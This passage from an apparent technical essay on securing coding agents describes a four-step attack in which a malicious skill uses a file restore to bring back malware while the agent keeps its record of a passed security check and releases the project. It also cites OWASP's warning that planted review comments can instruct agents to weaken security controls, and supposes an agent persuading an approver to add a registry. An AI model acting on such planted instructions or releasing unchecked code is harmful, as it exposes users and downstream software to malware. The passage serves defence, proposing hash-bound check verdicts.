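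Many harnesses let users rewind an agent to an earlier point, which can separate a security check from the thing it checked. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines 12 systems that save and restore an agent's work. Some restore the conversation, some the project's files, and some the whole machine. Cline, a coding agent, lets the user restore the files, the task history or both.

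They demonstrated an attack on Hermes, a general-purpose agent, in four steps.

1. A malicious skill tells the agent to remove malware from a project. Hermes saves a copy of the files before the edit, with the malware still in them.
2. The agent removes the malware and runs a trusted security check, which passes.
3. The skill causes an error, and the user responds by restoring the saved files. The malware returns, but the agent's record of the passed check remains.
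4. The agent releases the project without checking it again.

The attack required a user to choose that particular restore point, but it didn't require a forged file or an altered check. The same thing could happen by accident with libfoo. Suppose an agent upgrades it to 1.5 and a vulnerability scan comes back clean. If the user then rewinds the files, the lockfile returns to 1.4, but the conversation still shows a clean scan.

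To prevent this, the checker should tie each verdict to the hashes of the files it examined and treat a restore as a new request. The restored lockfile has a different hash, so the earlier verdict doesn't apply, and libfoo 1.4 fails rule 5. A final check at deployment would also catch it.

Rewinding does not undo changes outside the machine. If an agent has persuaded an approver to add a registry to *S*, restoring the project's files will not remove that registry, so the team has to withdraw the approval separately.

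### What published guidance recommends

Published advice for agents overlaps with these rules but mostly relies on the model or its user following it. Besides the line about preferring the latest stable release, the sample instructions from OpenSSF (2025) tell coding assistants to use each language's official package manager and identify container images by hash. They also tell assistants to set up signature checks that a server cluster enforces at deployment, which would turn part of rule 2 into an invariant if the agent that wrote the check couldn't later remove it. OpenSSF describes its recommendations as based on expert opinion and the literature, and invites experiments to improve them.

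Berkeley Lab, a US national laboratory, relies on human review. It tells its researchers to keep lockfiles authoritative and to read an agent's changes to them as carefully as any other code. It also warns that an agent makes security worse if it edits files faster than its user can read them, which is a fair criticism of depending on review alone.

The strongest support for rule 6 comes from the *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* by the security non-profit OWASP. It warns that when a developer asks an agent to "address review feedback", the code review can contain comments planted by an attacker with instructions to weaken security controls. It also lists error messages and release notes as places where such instructions can appear.

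*Package security defenses for AI agents* (2026) comes closest to an enforced rule. It recommends that a task stop and wait for human approval whenever an agent chooses a version that differs from the lockfile. It also recommends logging every install and alerting someone when an agent that was asked to fix a page's appearance installs a cryptography package. Stopping at every difference is too strict for an agent whose task is to update packages, but is a good default for other tasks.

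NIST's 2018 bulletin on code signing predates agents of this kind and is relevant mainly to rule 2.

The rules to prefer the latest stable release and to treat the lockfile as authoritative conflict when the lockfile names an older release, such as libfoo 1.4. With a version floor, the agent follows the lockfile if the release it names is at or above the floor, and otherwise has to upgrade or ask for an exception.
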